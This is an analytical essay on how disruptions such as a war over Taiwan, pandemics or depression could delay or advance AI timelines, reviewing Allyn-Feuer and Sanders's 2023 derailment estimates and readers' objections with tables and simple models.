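Forecasting sites can provide the probabilities of these disruptions, but estimates of the delays they would cause are harder to obtain. *Long list of AI questions* suggests asking how much less computing a dollar would buy 1, 2, 5 and 10 years after an invasion of Taiwan than it would have bought without one. The AI Futures Project's model could also help estimate the delays. Since August it has simulated the training of the leading AI model, so it can predict the effect of policies that reduce the available compute. A blockade would also reduce compute, though less evenly than these policies would.

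Forecasters also have to avoid counting the same risk twice. Recent growth trends already include the effects of shortages and the Iran war, so the list should contain only disruptions larger than those. The scenarios shouldn't overlap either. A war over Taiwan might bring attacks on data centers, so a forecaster who treats the two as independent would misjudge the chance of both happening.

### Disruptions matter less when AI is near

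If advanced AI is only a year away, there is little time for a disruption to happen first, and developers would already have many of the chips they needed. The next table combines these two effects. It uses the earlier chip-stock equation with 2.5-fold yearly growth and assumes a 5% chance each year of a disruption that permanently cuts chip production to 10% of its trend. That probability is within the range of the Taiwan forecasts discussed earlier.

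| Milestone due in | Chance that a disruption comes first | Average delay if it does | Average delay over all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5% | 1.4 years | 4 weeks |
| 2 years | 10% | 1.8 years | 2 months |
| 5 years | 23% | 2.2 years | 6 months |
| 10 years | 40% | 2.4 years | almost a year |

The first two rows are probably too high, since developers could cover a short-term shortage by taking chips from their customers.

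Someone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 can therefore ignore a disruption in Taiwan without changing the average date much. Ignoring it matters much more for distant milestones. In November 2025, Metaculus's median date for transformative AI was February 2044. If the chance of such a disruption is 5% a year, the chance of at least one before then is about 60%.

### Allyn-Feuer and Sanders on derailment

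The most detailed attempt to include such shocks in a published timeline is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an essay contest entry. It estimates the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) able to do nearly all human work at human cost or less will exist by 2043. Ari Allyn-Feuer led AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI.

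They multiplied the probabilities of ten conditions, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. Five are technical: the right algorithms (60%), fast learning (40%), running costs below $25 an hour (16%), cheap and capable robots (60%), and enough chips and power (46%). Together these give about 1%. The other five are the chances of avoiding derailment:

| Possible cause of derailment | Chance of avoiding it | How they reached the figure |
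|---|---|---|
| War | 70% | 40% chance of a severe war, with a 75% chance that it delays AGI past 2042 |
| Pandemics | 90% | 5% chance of derailment by a natural pandemic and 5% by an engineered one |
| Economic depression | 95% | 10% chance of a depression, half of which would delay AGI past the deadline |
| Regulation | 70% | Judgment, on the view that visible progress would alarm governments |
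| Caution advised by AI itself | 90% | Judgment |

The chance of avoiding all five derailments is 38%, which lowers the overall estimate from about 1% to 0.4%. War, pandemics and depression account for slightly more than half of that reduction on a logarithmic scale. The estimate would be low even with no allowance for derailment.

The war figure depends mainly on the risk of a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected forecasts that implied a 36% to 71% chance of such an attack within 15 years. They leaned towards the low end, then raised their estimate because they thought progress towards AGI would make war more likely.

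They ask whether a shock would push AGI past a deadline, which is a different question from the one in the mixture method. The answer depends on how much time is left when the shock comes. A war that delays AGI by three years derails an AGI due in 2041 but not one due in 2030. They therefore advise readers who expect AGI within 5 or 10 years to reduce the derailment odds substantially. For a deadline of 2100, they raise the chance of avoiding derailment by war to 90%, since AGI could arrive in time even after decades of delay. Their total for 2100 is about 41%.

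### Objections to multiplying

Multiplying the probabilities of ten uncertain conditions nearly always gives a small number. In the online discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, a commenter named Paul argued that most of the conditions are not strictly necessary. A war or a chip shortage makes AGI harder to build, but unusually good algorithms could make up for it. He thought forecasters should add up the difficulties and compare them with the progress available to overcome them.

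His example was a sum of five random quantities. The sum is above its average half the time. Someone who estimates that chance by requiring all five quantities to be above their own averages gets 1/2^5, or about 3%.

The authors replied that their 70% is the chance that war doesn't delay AGI beyond the deadline, not the chance that war doesn't happen. They expect most wars not to cause such a delay. They also thought AGI would probably arrive late in the period if it arrived at all, which would leave little time to recover from a shock. They agreed that AGI would be much harder to derail if it turned out to be easy to achieve.

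This is a reasonable defense of the war estimate, but it doesn't answer Paul's objection to the technical conditions. The 70% depends on those conditions too, because it assumes AGI is so difficult that it would arrive only just before the deadline. Anyone who rejects the technical estimates would therefore also have to revise the derailment estimates.

Another reader pointed out that the list includes events that could delay AGI past the deadline but none that could bring it forward, such as a race between countries, breakthroughs made by an early and expensive AGI, or a surge of investment. Giving each of these a 5% chance raised the reader's probability of AGI by the deadline from 0.4% to about 14%. Even 1% for each would give about 3%. The authors agreed that it was very reasonable to include such events. A mixture of timelines is likewise biased towards late dates if it includes only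 events that delay AGI.

### Is TSMC indispensable?

Another objection was that AGI doesn't depend on TSMC. In 2023, Samsung was perhaps one generation behind TSMC and Intel perhaps two, and Nvidia had recently used Samsung to make some of its leading graphics chips.

According to the paper, losing TSMC would delay AGI by a few years but not make it impossible. Nvidia would have to move its designs to Samsung, and someone would have to build new fabs for TSMC's other customers. If AGI was likely to come in the last 5 or 10 years before 2043, the paper puts the chance that a delay of a few years would push it past that deadline at roughly even.

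They conceded more to a reader who noticed a tension between two of their conditions. If the world had massively expanded chip production, as one condition requires, Taiwan would probably make a smaller share of the chips, and its loss would matter less. They called this a great criticism and said they might have relied too much on the present distribution of factories.

### How the assumptions look at the end of 2026

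So far, chip production has remained concentrated in Taiwan, so the claim that losing the island's fabs would cost years has held up well.

In 2023 the authors doubted that Nvidia could outbid Apple for scarce capacity. High-performance computing now brings TSMC three times as much revenue as smartphones, so AI companies are in a much stronger position. But the authors warned that after an AI boom there might be no spare capacity left to move to, which is already nearly true of memory and packaging.

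Their assumption about the pace of AI looks weaker. They expected early AI to speed up further progress only gradually, because no earlier technology had caused a sudden jump. Chip-design software, for example, didn't visibly speed up Moore's law. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic's AI was improving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company to reach this conclusion, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the figure. METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, according to Lifland and colleagues.

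Faster progress would lower the derailment estimates even if the annual risk of war stayed the same. A 40% chance of severe war between mid-2023 and the end of 2042, spread evenly, is about 2.6% a year, or only 5% over the next two years.

However, a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would not meet Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's definition of AGI, which also requires cheap robots and enough chips to do most of the world's work. METR's result concerns software, and nobody has shown a similar acceleration in building fabs or power stations. A war in the 2030s could still delay the full transformation of the economy in the way Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe.

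### Could the race for AI cause the war?

The calculations above use the same probability of war for every year, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that the risk would rise as AGI approached. A government that saw a rival close to AGI might fear for its exports, economy and military power, and attack while it still could.

If they are right, a forecaster should tie the risk of war to the state of AI as well as to the calendar. Suppose the yearly risk is 3% until two years before the milestone and 9% after that:

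| Milestone due in | Chance of war first at 3% a year | Chance if the risk triples in the last two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6% | 17% |
| 10 years | 26% | 35% |

The dangerous period adds 9 to 11 percentage points whether AI is near or far away. A short timeline therefore gives less protection from war than the constant-risk calculation implies. A war in that period would cause less delay through lost chip production. But a government that started a war because of AI would be more likely to attack data centers as well, and large, sustained attacks could delay AI by one to five years.

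A war over Taiwan that began for other reasons could also turn into a war about AI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* considers a case where leaders first recognize the importance of AGI during the fighting. It predicts attacks on fabs and data centers, secret state projects and little room for safety research or agreements. Such a war could delay AI much longer than the loss of Taiwan's fabs alone would, because it would also damage the existing stock of chips.

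### When could extra spending outweigh lost chips?

War might also lead governments to spend far more on AI. In another exchange about *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, one participant gave a "maybe 20%" chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make AGI by 2043 more likely. They thought the chance was higher for a war before about 2030 and near zero for one in 2041. An early war would leave time to build new factories before 2043.

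In the first years, money could buy few additional chips, because the surviving factories would already be selling everything they made. A government could still move existing chips from other uses to AI research. If this multiplies a developer's research compute by k, and chip production falls to 10% of its trend, the developer stays ahead of its undisturbed path as long as:

k × (0.9 + 0.1 × 2.5^t) > 2.5^t

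The table applies this to reallocations described earlier:

| Reallocation | Gain in research compute (k) | Time ahead of the undisturbed path |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic stops serving users | 1.5× | 6 months |
| OpenAI stops serving users | 2× | 11 months |
| Five leading developers take over all operating AI chips | 5× | 2.4 years |
| One developer receives 90% of American AI compute | 9.5× | 5.6 years |

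A war could therefore bring a milestone forward if that milestone was near and the government quickly concentrated the country's chips. The last row is the least reliable because it depends on the assumption that the leading developer's share of American compute would have stayed at 15% without a war. If that share had grown instead, the advantage would end sooner.

The government would also have to use the chips for general AI research. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders warn that a war effort could take computing away from AGI. AI experts, many of whom live in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, could also be drafted or killed. The two think losing thousands of them could set AI back by years. A commenter on *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* expects a war to be too short for military research to make up for the chip shortage.

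Some of the extra spending could come before any fighting. The same commenter says the prospect of an invasion is already encouraging work on drones. If fear of war also led governments to fund general AI research while Taiwan's fabs were still running, AI could arrive sooner. That fear could also discourage investment in new Taiwanese factories, though TSMC's expansion plans show no sign of this yet.

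A mixture of timelines can include both outcomes by giving some scenarios a negative delay. If a fifth of Taiwan wars brought AI forward by one year and the rest delayed it by three, the average delay from a war would be:

0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.2 years
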